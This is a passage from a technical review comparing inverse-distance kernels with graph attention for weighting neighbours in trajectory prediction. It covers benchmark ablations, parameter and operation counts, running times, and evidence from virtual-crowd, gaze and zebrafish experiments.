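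The all-ones kernel gives a rough idea of how much these other differences matter. With it, Social-STGCNN scores 0.49/0.79, roughly matching Social-BiGAT's ADE with a much lower FDE, even though its weights carry no information about who is near. The full FDE gap between the two models is 0.25 metres, and 0.21 metres of that remains with the all-ones kernel, so inverse distance accounts for at most 0.04 metres.

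The gap is widest on UNIV, where Social-BiGAT's final error is 1.32 and Social-STGCNN's is 0.79. According to the HighGraph paper, UNIV's training sequences contain 4.4 pedestrians on average and its test sequences 25.6. Attention need not be the cause of Social-BiGAT's high error, even though a softmax trained on a few neighbours might well cope badly with two dozen. Social-GAN, an earlier recurrent model that weights all neighbours equally, has a similar final error of 1.26 on UNIV.

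### Adding attention to a kernel

*Attention-aware Social Graph Transformer Networks for Stochastic Trajectory Prediction* provides the closest thing to a fair test. Its basic model, SGTN, has a graph layer with inverse-distance weights, followed by a Transformer that extends the paths in time. A second version computes attention coefficients from the weight matrix and multiplies each kernel weight by its coefficient. A third version, with sparse attention, keeps a kernel weight if its coefficient is above 0.5 and otherwise sets it to zero.

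The table compares the versions on three kinds of data. The highway score is the root mean square error (RMSE) in metres after 5 seconds, using the best of 6 samples. RMSE gives large errors more weight than a plain average does. The last column gives ADE and FDE in metres for pedestrians among cars and cyclists, based on one prediction per pedestrian.

| Weights | ETH-UCY | Highway vehicles | Pedestrians in mixed traffic |
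|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse distance | 0.20/0.28 | 2.45 | 0.91/1.98 |
| With attention | 0.21/0.27 | 2.21 | 0.85/1.82 |
| With sparse attention | 0.23/0.29 | 1.76 | 0.90/1.95 |

Attention made essentially no difference to the error on ETH-UCY. On the highway, it reduced the error by 10%, and sparse attention reduced it by 28%. The paper attributes this to drivers concentrating on a few vehicles, such as the one ahead or one that is merging, while pedestrians watch everyone around them.

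Softmax coefficients sum to one, so at most one can exceed the threshold of 0.5, and each agent keeps at most one neighbour. One neighbour may be enough for a driver behind another car. For pedestrians, discarding all the others raised the ADE by only 0.03 metres, which suggests that the discarded neighbours had contributed little to the predictions on this benchmark.

This comparison is a limited test of attention because the attention mechanism receives only the matrix of kernel weights. It can reweight distances but cannot use a person's direction or earlier path, which a GAT could. The paper also does not report how much the errors vary between training runs. Removing the matrix on ETH, so that no information passed between people, raised the errors from 0.40/0.59 to 0.46/0.71. This was about as much as doubling two widths in the Transformer, which raised them to 0.47/0.66.

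SGTN's errors are much lower than Social-STGCNN's, but the scoring may account for part of the gap. The paper describes drawing 20 samples and finding the position closest to the truth. If the scoring picks this position separately in each frame, it can combine the best parts of different samples, which is easier than finding one good path. That would also explain why the final error on UNIV (0.18) is barely larger than the average error (0.16), even though errors normally grow with time. The three versions share the same scoring, so the comparison between them still holds.

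### A kernel based on where paths cross

HighGraph's kernel produced the largest improvement that any of these papers attributes to a change of formula. It extends each person's last step into a straight line and finds the point where the two lines cross. With $d_{ij}$ for the distance between two people, and $c_i$ and $c_j$ for their distances from the crossing point, the weight is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_{ij}\,(c_i + c_j)}$$

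If the lines do not cross ahead of both people, the weight is zero. Two people walking at right angles get a weight of 0.09 when each is 2 metres from the crossing point, and 0.35 when each is 1 metre away. The formula ignores speed, so two people who will reach the crossing point at very different times can get the same weight as two who are on course to collide.

In Social-STGCNN, this kernel scored 0.39/0.61, compared with 0.44/0.75 for the original kernel and 0.49/0.79 for a kernel of all ones. Without the factor $d_{ij}$, it scored 0.43/0.71. The improvement is large enough to take seriously, but the scores for the two older kernels match the published ones exactly, which suggests that the comparison did not retrain them.

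It is less clear how much of HighGraph's success comes from the kernel, because two results are hard to reconcile. The complete model, which also has a new graph layer that passes information through chains of people, scores 0.39/0.59, almost the same as the kernel alone. But the paper also reports that the new layer contributed more than the kernel on ETH-UCY.

Adding HighGraph to other models also helps less as the predictor gets better. The table shows the averages before and after adding it. EigenTrajectory describes paths with a small set of numbers and is combined here with SGCN, which builds a sparse graph of one-way links.

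| Predictor | Without HighGraph | With HighGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Social-GAN | 0.60/1.21 | 0.53/1.04 |
| BiTraP | 0.27/0.50 | 0.24/0.41 |
| SocialVAE | 0.21/0.33 | 0.20/0.30 |
| EigenTrajectory with SGCN | 0.22/0.38 | 0.21/0.36 |

Here the module is added to the network and does not replace its weights, so some of the gain may come from the extra layers. The difference between Social-GAN and SocialVAE is still several times larger than any gain the module gave either, so on this benchmark the method of generating paths has mattered more than the method of weighting neighbours.

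### Position, velocity and type of road user

*Social Force Embedded Mixed Graph Convolutional Network for Multi-class Trajectory Prediction* gives the strongest evidence that a distance kernel can help. Its model, SFEM-GCN, uses a learned layer to merge a matrix of inverse distances, a matrix of inverse velocity differences, and a matrix learned from the type of road user, such as pedestrian, cyclist or car. The paper reports the model's errors, in pixels, on the Stanford Drone Dataset with each matrix removed in turn.

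| Version | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| All three matrices | 15.31 | 25.72 |
| Without type of road user | 17.46 | 28.68 |
| Without velocity | 19.88 | 28.25 |
| Without position | 26.65 | 52.09 |

Removing the position matrix doubled the final error. The other two effects are less convincing, because changing only the numbers of layers in the complete model produced ADEs from 15.31 to 25.84 and FDEs from 25.72 to 45.93. Only the version without position in the table did worse than all of those settings.

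Scores from different papers are risky to compare, even for the same model on the same dataset. SFEM-GCN's paper lists Social-STGCNN at 26.46/42.71 pixels on the drone data, while HighGraph's lists it at 20.60/33.10. The papers may have selected different scenes or road users. For Trajectron++ on ETH-UCY, SGTN's paper gives 0.19/0.41, but Makansi and colleagues measured 0.30/0.51.

### Mixed designs in 2026

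Recent models often use both methods. *MAVEN-T*, which combines a distance kernel with attention, trains a large network and a smaller one that learns from it. Removing the attention encoder from the smaller network raised its average RMSE on highway data from 1.50 to 1.71 metres, more than removing any other part did.

That result shows that encoding the neighbours helps, but not that attention in particular does, because the paper does not test the distance kernel alone. The paper does use five random seeds. It calls its attention GATv2, but the printed formula is the scoring function of the original GAT, which ranks a given set of neighbours in the same order for every agent.

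### Scoring one prediction instead of 20

The ranking of models changes if each is limited to a single prediction. *Attentional-GCNN* took the most likely path from each probabilistic model and compared it with simpler methods on ETH-UCY.

| Model | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| SR-LSTM (recurrent) | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Constant velocity | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Attentional-GCNN, trained for one prediction | 0.55 | 0.98 |
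| Attentional-GCNN, most likely path | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| Social-STGCNN, most likely path | 0.68 | 1.34 |

The constant-velocity model assumes that each person keeps walking at the same speed and in the same direction, and it ignores everyone else. It beat Social-STGCNN by 0.20 metres in ADE and 0.36 metres in FDE. This fits the finding that removing the neighbours from a trained Social-STGCNN left its average errors unchanged. On these scenes, a robot that has to act on one forecast would have done better with the constant-velocity model than with Social-STGCNN.

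The constant-velocity model did far worse on a noisier dataset that the same researchers recorded from a vehicle, with errors of 1.1/1.76. On that dataset, Social-STGCNN scored 0.30/0.29, slightly better than Attentional-GCNN at 0.32/0.31, with 20 attempts each. The distance softmax that looked better on ETH-UCY therefore lost its advantage in the setting closest to actual use.

Counting collisions between predicted paths tests interaction more directly than ADE. The SGTN paper reports the share of test cases in which the predicted paths of different people collide, using a collision threshold of 0.2 metres. On UNIV, the rate was 9.11% for Social-STGCNN and 4.89% for SGTN. Both models use an inverse weight that the designer fixed in advance, so SGTN's lower rate must come largely from the rest of the network.

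### How many parameters attention adds

Social-STGCNN has 7,563 parameters. Its graph layer turns 2 input features per person into 5 output features, and its kernel adds no parameters. Replacing the kernel with one GAT head would add a vector $a$ with 10 parameters, two for each output feature. The total would rise to 7,573, an increase of 0.13%.

GATv2 needs slightly more parameters than GAT. With separate matrices for the two agents, it adds 15 parameters, 10 in a second matrix and 5 in a vector. The difference is larger in wide networks. When each agent has 64 features before and after the layer, GAT adds 128 parameters and GATv2 adds 4,160, about as many as the 4,096 already in the message matrix.

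So Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado's complaint about extra learnable parameters is wrong for a GAT head in their own architecture. It could be right for a wide GATv2 layer, or for complete models such as Social-BiGAT, whose recurrent networks also add parameters.

### Counting the operations

When $N$ agents are all linked to each other and to themselves, with $F$ input features and $F'$ output features, both methods need $NFF'$ multiplications to compute the messages and $N^2F'$ to compute their weighted sums. They differ in how they compute the weights. The table lists the number of multiplications and divisions for one frame with 15 people, 2 input features and 5 output features, assuming LeakyReLU takes one multiplication for each number it receives.

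| Step | Inverse distance | GAT | GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Weights, including normalisation | 765 | 600 | 2,625 |
| Weighted sum | 1,125 | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| Total | 2,040 | 1,875 | 3,900 |
| Square roots or exponentials | 120 | 225 | 225 |

GAT takes about as much computation as the kernel because it can compute each person's half of the score once and reuse it for every link. GATv2 has to process all 5 features separately for every link, so it takes about twice as many operations in total. A graphics processor does trillions of operations per second, so the difference would be hard to notice at this size.

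With 30 people instead of 15, the weighted sum and the pairwise weights take about four times as many operations under all three methods.

A kernel has one advantage in training, which is that a program can compute all the matrices once, store them, and reuse them in each of the 250 passes through the data, because the recorded positions never change. Attention coefficients change whenever the parameters do, so the network has to recompute them on every pass and also compute gradients for the scores. A model running on a robot loses the kernel's saving because the positions change with every frame, so the program has to recompute the matrices.

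### Measured running times

Mohamed and colleagues report that Social-STGCNN takes 0.002 seconds per inference step, while Social-GAN, the fastest of the four recurrent models they timed, takes 0.0968 seconds. The figure "48 times faster" comes from these timings. The comparison includes no graph attention network. Social-STGCNN would be just as fast if its inverse-distance weights were all replaced with ones, so its speed comes from avoiding recurrence and pooling, not from the kernel's formula.

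The published time also seems to exclude the construction of the weighted adjacency matrix. *Attentional-GCNN* excludes this step from its timings too, but reports it separately. On the hardware used in that paper, Social-STGCNN took 4.2 milliseconds to run and building the graph took another 19, for a total of about 23. Social-GAN took 92 milliseconds, so including graph construction reduces Social-STGCNN's speed advantage over it to a factor of four.

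The same comparison includes PCGAN, a recurrent model with attention, which took 18.6 milliseconds, slightly less than the kernel model when the time to build the graph is included. The kernel model's program built the matrix on a CPU with code that the researchers call unoptimised, although by the count above, the arithmetic for eight frames is tiny. The implementation can therefore affect speed far more than whether the weights are learned, so this result doesn't show that kernels are slow.

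Timings from different papers are even less comparable than errors. SFEM-GCN's paper reports 0.302 seconds for Social-STGCNN, about 150 times the figure in the original Social-STGCNN paper. For its own model, which uses three matrices instead of Social-STGCNN's one, it reports 0.276 seconds and 4,420 parameters. It doesn't report timings for any attention model.

In *MAVEN-T*, the attention encoder took 6.8 of 36.4 milliseconds in the large network and 3.4 of 14.6 in the small one, on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles. A kernel that took no time to compute would therefore save at most about 19% of the total time in the large network and 23% in the small one. The real saving would be smaller because the encoder also computes and combines the messages. Increasing the number of surrounding vehicles from 5 to 30 raised the small network's time from 11.2 to 18.4 milliseconds, so the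 quadratic growth that worries Nguyen and Liu was not yet a bottleneck.

This literature seems to lack a timing comparison that swaps a kernel for an attention layer inside one network on the same machine. The experiment would take little work because Social-STGCNN is small, its code is public, and the swap changes a few lines.

### The cost of choosing a kernel

The two main kernel papers report training for 250 passes through the data in batches of 128, but not how long this took, so there is no baseline for judging whether attention models take longer to train.

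A fair comparison of training time would also include the search for the kernel. Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado tried eight variants on five train-and-test splits each, which makes 40 training runs. An attention model learns its weighting during training, so one design needs only five runs. If the network is otherwise the same, attention would take longer in total only if each of its runs took more than eight times as long as a kernel run. Mohamed and colleagues compared five kernels on the same five splits, which makes 25 runs.

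Attention also involves choices, such as the number of heads and the scoring function, and it may need several random starts because its coefficients can differ between runs. Adopting a published kernel avoids repeating the search, but the best of the eight variants changed with the scene, so a careful user would probably want to repeat at least part of it.

A reader who picks the best of the table's eight variants by their scores on the test scenes is likely to overestimate its accuracy, because some variant will come out ahead by chance even if all eight are equally good. Choosing the kernel on separate validation scenes and then testing it once would give a less biased estimate.

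### Learning from less data

Kernels ought to have their clearest advantage when training data are scarce, because the network doesn't have to learn which pedestrians matter. Mohamed and colleagues trained Social-STGCNN on random subsets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the data. With 20%, it already had a lower ADE than Social-GAN trained on the same subset.

Social-STGCNN attributes its data efficiency to its small number of parameters, which is reasonable, since Social-GAN has six times as many. This efficiency is little evidence for the kernel, because an attention version of Social-STGCNN would be almost exactly as small. Testing whether the kernel itself reduces the training data needed would require training the attention, inverse-distance and all-ones versions on the same subsets, each from several random starts.

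## What experiments on people and animals say about neighbour weights

Researchers have to change what a neighbour does and watch how a real pedestrian responds to find out whether a weight matches what influences that pedestrian, which is the third sense of "explainable". Accuracy scores and tests on trained models can't show this. Psychologists have run such experiments with virtual crowds, and kernel designers cite their results. The experiments support giving nearer people more weight, but not basing the weight on distance alone.

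### Walking with a virtual crowd

In *Local interactions underlying collective motion in human crowds* (2018), Rio, Dachner and Warren had volunteers walk across a large room wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a crowd walking in the same direction. The researchers controlled twelve of the virtual people, five about 1.5 metres from the volunteer and seven about 3.5 metres away. Partway through a trial, some of the twelve turned 10 degrees to one side or changed speed by 0.3 metres per second, and the researchers measured how far the volunteer followed. Because nothing else in the scene changed, the volunteer was responding to those neighbours and not to a shared cause such as a red light.

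Three experiments had ten volunteers each. In the first, the volunteers' response grew in proportion to the number of people who turned, which fits the weighted sum that both attention and kernel layers compute. In the second, people in the near row had more effect than people in the far row. The third compared neighbours straight ahead with neighbours in sectors centred up to 30 degrees to either side. Direction made no overall difference, although distant people at the sides had less effect on the volunteer's heading.

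The experimenters told the volunteers to stay with the crowd, so these experiments measured how people follow others. They provide little evidence about how people respond to an oncoming stranger, which a pedestrian model also has to predict.

### Where the limit of 4 to 5 metres comes from

Two rows of virtual people are not enough to draw a curve. Rio and colleagues took theirs from recordings of groups of 16 and 20 people who wandered around a hall while staying together. For each distance, they averaged the difference in walking direction between the person nearest the centre and everyone else. It was 15 to 25 degrees within 2 metres and 30 to 40 degrees at 3 to 4 metres. They rescaled these differences to run from 0 to 1, subtracted them from 1, and fitted

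$$w(d) = \frac{9.2}{e^{1.3d} + 9.2}$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres. The table compares this curve with the two standard kernels for neighbours at 1, 2 and 4 metres, after dividing each set of weights by its sum.

| Neighbour | Fitted curve, raw | Fitted curve, divided by sum | Inverse distance | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 2 m | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
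| 4 m | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Neither inverse distance nor exponential decay matches the fitted curve throughout. From 1 to 2 metres the fitted weight falls by a factor of 1.8, closer to inverse distance (2) than to exponential decay (2.7). From 2 to 4 metres it falls by a factor of 8.4, closer to exponential decay (7.4).

Experiments on crowds show that neighbour weights decrease between 1.5 and 3.5 metres. Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado write that these experiments revealed a decay to zero at 4 to 5 metres, but the zero comes from the recordings, and partly from rescaling the values to the range 0 to 1. This rescaling gives a weight of zero to whichever distance has the largest difference in direction, even if people at that distance still have some influence. Agreement in direction can also be indirect. Rio and colleagues suggest that the central person's slow response to some distant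 people may have passed through someone in between.

The recordings also showed that people ahead turned before the central person and people behind turned afterwards. Influence in these groups therefore ran mostly from front to back, but the kernels in Social-STGCNN give each pair the same weight in both directions.

### Distance, rank or visibility

A fixed radius is only one way to define a neighbourhood. Starlings seem to respond to their nearest six or seven neighbours, however far away those are. In *Is the neighborhood of interaction in human crowds metric, topological, or visual?*, Wirth, Dachner and colleagues (2023) tested whether a neighbour's influence on a person walking in a crowd depends on distance, on rank in order of distance, or on what the walker can see.

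Distance and rank are normally correlated, so the researchers separated them by changing the density of a virtual crowd of twelve. In their first experiment, the two rows stood at 1.5 and 3.5 metres or at 3.5 and 7.5 metres, and a random subset turned. In the second, the nearest four people stayed about 1.5 to 2.1 metres away, while the other eight stood either just behind them or up to 11 metres away. Two or all four of the nearest people turned.

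| Experiment | What the denser crowd changed | Prediction from distance | Prediction from rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random people turn | Everyone is closer | Stronger response | No change | Stronger response |
| Nearest people turn | Those who don't turn are closer | Weaker response | No change | Weaker response |

Rank did not explain the results of the first two experiments. A third experiment, with real groups of 10, 16 and 20 people, also gave evidence against it, because neighbours of the same rank walked in more similar directions when the group was denser.

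In both virtual-crowd experiments, distance correctly predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. In the first experiment, the model with the 2018 curve and a visual model had similar average heading errors, at 2.06 and 1.96 degrees respectively. In the second, the model with the 2018 curve predicted turns that were too large, and its average error was 1.48 degrees, compared with 1.18 for the visual model and about 0.75 expected from noise alone.

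In the visual model, a neighbour's influence depends on how fast their image moves or grows in the walker's view, multiplied by the share of their body that is visible. Images of distant people move more slowly, so the model needs no separate distance term. In the real groups, people within 2.75 metres of each other were better aligned in the denser crowd, but those farther apart were worse aligned. This contradicts the prediction from distance, but the visual model accounts for it because a denser crowd would hide more of the people at the back.

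The experimental evidence against weighting neighbours by rank also matters for how a network normalises its weights. The normalised Laplacian that Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado print cancels any change that scales all the raw weights equally, including any change to the single weight between two people alone. Without a distance limit, their inverse-distance weights therefore stay the same when a crowd spreads out evenly, a prediction the experiments contradicted. Adding a self-link of fixed weight, as Social-STGCNN does, makes the weights depend on density again.

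### People hidden behind other people

In *The visual coupling between neighbours explains local interactions underlying human 'flocking'*, Dachner, Wirth and colleagues (2022) measured the effects of distance and occlusion separately. In one experiment the crowd was a single row, so nobody blocked the view of anyone else, and the whole row turned by 10 degrees. Volunteers turned by 9.55 degrees when the row was 1.8 metres away and still turned by 5.16 degrees when it was 8 metres away. The 2018 curve gives a person at 8 metres a weight of about 0.0003.

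The other experiment had three rows, 2 metres apart, and only one row turned. The response was much weaker when the middle row turned than when the front row did, and it was close to zero when the back row turned. The limit of 4 to 5 metres therefore seems to describe how far people can see into a fairly dense group. It would be a poor rule for a quiet square, where someone 8 metres away is in plain sight.

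A kernel that depends only on distance can't represent the effect of occlusion. Suppose each person is 0.4 metres wide, and one stands 2 metres ahead of a pedestrian while another stands directly behind the first, 4 metres from the pedestrian. The second person is completely hidden. If that person steps about 0.6 metres sideways, they become fully visible, but their distance hardly changes, so the inverse-distance weight stays at about 0.25.

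A designer could add visibility to a kernel without any training, because it can be computed from everyone's positions. The weight for a pair would then depend on other people's positions too. A single layer of GAT or GATv2 also scores each neighbour separately, so it can't account for someone blocking the view unless the input features already contain that information.

The single-row experiment also showed that rows of two, four and eight people produced about the same response, so volunteers seemed to average their neighbours, but the average had less effect when the row was farther away. Neither kind of network reproduces this pattern automatically. A softmax without a self-link averages too, but the neighbours' weights always sum to one, whatever their distance. With inverse-distance weights and a self-link of 1, dividing by the sum gives two people at 8 metres a total weight of 0.2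 and eight people a total of 0.5, so the total rises with the number of people. Later layers could learn to correct either mismatch.

On recordings of real groups, the visual model predicted heading better than the distance model (an error of 15.0 degrees against 22.9) but speed worse (0.224 metres per second against 0.146). When the front of a group made a U-turn and came back, the visual model's simulated walker slowed down and backed away, while the real people kept walking.

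### The source for the 180-degree field of view

Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado cite one study, *Eye-Head Coordination for the Steering of Locomotion in Humans* (Grasso et al., 1998), for the claims that people have a 180-degree field of view and that they face the way they walk. Grasso et al. recorded the head and gaze direction of six volunteers who walked around 90-degree corners, in the light and with their eyes closed. The results are evidence about where people face, which is all Dachner and colleagues cite the study for, but not about how wide their view is.

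In the same study, the volunteers turned their heads and eyes towards the new direction about a second before their bodies, which is two or three frames in ETH-UCY. A field of view centred on current velocity therefore points the wrong way just before a turn.

A field of view about 180 degrees wide is reasonable for human vision, and Rio and colleagues use it in their model. But their headset displayed only 90 degrees at a time, so the experiments with virtual crowds could not show where influence stops at the sides. The evidence that people behind matter less comes from the delays in the recordings. None of this supports the printed view rule, which compares walking directions and ignores where the neighbour is.

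### Weights trained on human gaze

Another way to get weights from people is to record where they look. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Navigation in Crowds by Graph Convolutional Networks*, had people steer a robot through a crowd with a joystick while watching from overhead. An eye tracker recorded their gaze, and each person in the crowd received a weight based on how close the gaze fell to them. A small network was then trained on about 1,700 examples to predict these weights from positions and velocities.

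The researchers put four kinds of weight into the same navigation network and tested each on crowds from five recorded scenes. One was self-attention, taken from an earlier navigation model, SARL. Another was a Gaussian distance kernel whose width they had tuned for success. It would give neighbours at 1, 2 and 4 metres weights of 0.82, 0.18 and almost zero.

| Weights | Correlation with gaze | Robot reached its goal | Average time |
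|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on gaze | 0.74 | 73.5% | 11.2 s |
| Equal | not reported | 70.0% | 10.6 s |
| Self-attention | 0.63 | 67.0% | 12.6 s |
| Distance | 0.61 | 66.5% | 11.5 s |

Gaze-trained weights had the highest success rate, but equal weights, which treat all neighbours alike, came second and gave the shortest times. Learned self-attention and a tuned distance kernel both did worse than equal weights. But in the densest scene, with about 30 people per frame, equal weights had the lowest success rate (38.7%, against 45.3% for gaze-trained weights). The paper reports one figure per scene, without the spread over training runs, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

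The same group then used gaze to predict pedestrians' paths. In *AVGCN* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021), they recorded participants' gaze as they steered a virtual pedestrian, again from overhead. From above, participants could see what was behind the pedestrian. In one example, a participant looked at two people close behind, whom a real pedestrian would not have seen. Liu and colleagues therefore set the weight to zero for anyone outside a 120-degree view centred on the pedestrian's walking direction. They chose 120 degrees because it gave the best predictions on validation data.

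The table shows ADE and FDE on ETH-UCY for the best of 20 samples. The last column is calculated from the published scores and leaves out the ETH scene.

| Weights | All five scenes | Without ETH |
|---|---|---|
| No attention or view limit | 0.474/0.958 | 0.413/0.845 |
| View limit only | 0.454/0.884 | 0.395/0.790 |
| Gaze only | 0.440/0.872 | 0.360/0.755 |
| Gaze and view limit | 0.416/0.824 | 0.365/0.765 |

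The second row is better evidence for a field of view than anything in the kernel papers, because its rule uses the neighbour's position. But adding the field-of-view limit to the gaze weights helped only on ETH. The comparison includes neither a distance kernel nor a GAT. The attention network also learned partly from motion-prediction errors, so its weights do not reflect gaze alone.

Gaze is also an imperfect guide to influence. People can look at someone without changing course, and can avoid someone they see only from the corner of an eye. The recordings show what mattered to a person using a joystick and viewing the scene from above, which is a different task from a pedestrian's.

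### Learned weights that a person can plot

A designer can train the function that computes the weights instead of fixing its formula in advance. If the function has only a few inputs, a person can still understand it by plotting it.

Heras, Romero-Ferrero and colleagues (2019), in *Deep attention networks reveal the rules of collective motion in zebrafish*, did this with videos of 60 to 100 young fish. Their network predicts whether a fish will have turned right or left one second later, from its own motion and its 25 nearest neighbours:

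$$z = \sum_i \frac{W_i}{\sum_j W_j}\,\Pi_i, \qquad p(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$\Pi_i$ is a single number that gives the direction and strength of the turn that neighbour $i$ favours. $W_i$ is the neighbour's weight, which depends on only four numbers, the speeds of the two fish and the two coordinates of the neighbour's position. Separate neural networks with thousands of parameters compute $\Pi$ and $W$, but a reader can map either one by fixing some inputs and varying the rest.

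This design also lets us calculate each neighbour's contribution to the result directly, as its normalised weight times $\Pi_i$. This is harder with ordinary attention, where the message is a long list of numbers and further layers follow. Suppose one neighbour has a weight of 0.6 and a $\Pi$ of 1, and another has a weight of 0.4 and a $\Pi$ of −2. Their contributions are 0.6 and −0.8, so the neighbour with the smaller weight has the larger effect. The contributions sum to a $z$ of −0.2, which gives a 45% probability of turning right.

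The weights were higher for neighbours that were close, in front or to the side, moving fast, or on a collision course. The restrictions reduced accuracy only slightly. For turns between 20 and 160 degrees, the network predicted the correct side about 85.2% of the time, compared with 85.6% for a network without the restrictions and 60% for one that used only the fish's own motion.

Heras and colleagues tested the method on simulated fish with known rules for avoiding, aligning with and approaching others. The network recovered the shape and size of each zone, including an elliptical zone and a blind angle. When it had each neighbour's rank as an extra input, it also recovered the average number of neighbours that each simulated fish responded to, from 3 to 23. The estimate was $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the weights. By this measure, four equal weights count as 4 neighbours, and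 weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 count as 1.8. For real fish in groups of 100, the average was 16.6.

Second, they shifted each fish's track in time, so that the "neighbours" at any moment had not been there. A network trained on these data was right 70.3% of the time, and its weights had almost no structure. One pattern remained: the fish still seemed to turn the opposite way to neighbours in a region behind it. The researchers attribute this to the tank walls. Without the check, it would have looked like a rule of social behaviour. Researchers studying pedestrians could run the same control on their attention weights.

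Romero-Ferrero, Heras and colleagues (2023) showed the direction of influence more clearly in *A study of transfer of information in animal collectives*. They taught five fish that a light meant food and put them with ten fish that had learned to ignore it. When the light came on, the first trained fish reacted after about 0.5 seconds and the first untrained fish after about 1.2, so the untrained fish must have been following the others. The learned weights were again higher for faster neighbours, and position hardly mattered once a neighbour was moving fast enough. Training the model only on periods when the light was off gave the same result. If people behave similarly, a distance kernel omits an important factor, because it does not include speed. *Learning the rules of collective cell migration using deep attention networks* applies the approach to moving cells.

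### Estimating the kernel from recorded paths

If distance really is what matters, the kernel itself can come from data. Lu, Maggioni and colleagues (2018), in *Nonparametric inference of interaction laws in systems of agents from trajectory data*, estimate it without assuming a formula such as $1/d$ or $\exp(-d)$. In a simple system of this kind, each agent's velocity is

$$\dot{x}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \phi(\lVert x_j - x_i\rVert)\,(x_j - x_i)$$

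Recordings supply the positions and velocities, so the kernel $\phi$ is the only unknown, and regression can find the best-fitting curve. Because $\phi$ depends on one number, learning it takes far less data than learning a function of all the agents' positions at once. Lu and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind and test the estimates on model systems including particles, flocks, predators and prey, and the spread of opinions.

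Estimating a kernel from data gives a graph of weight against distance that is as readable as a hand-written kernel and less arbitrary, but it still rests on the assumption that only distance matters. The 2018 crowd curve was also estimated from recordings, of people 1 to 3 metres from their nearest neighbour, and its weights partly reflected the occlusion typical of such groups. It failed in a virtual crowd with different spacing. An estimated kernel for pedestrians would need testing at several densities before anyone could treat it as a fact about people.

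### A realistic kernel in a trained predictor

A kernel that described human behaviour perfectly could still misdescribe the network that contains it, because the trained layers might not use its weights. Makansi and colleagues removed every neighbour from Social-STGCNN without changing its average errors, and the same could happen if the network were given better weights, such as the visual model's.

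Accurate prediction may even require different weights from those that accurately describe influence. Suppose three people walk in a line and the one at the front stops. The last person can't see the front one and isn't responding to them yet, but a predictor that gives the front person a high weight will predict the last person's stop earlier. This may be one reason why exponential decay, which designers justify with the crowd experiments, was less accurate on average than inverse distance.

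Researchers could also test a trained network on the virtual crowds by turning the same neighbours by 10 degrees and comparing the change in its predicted path with the change in the volunteers' paths. A network that responded to the row in front but not to the hidden row behind would be relying on the same neighbours as people do, whatever its weights were.
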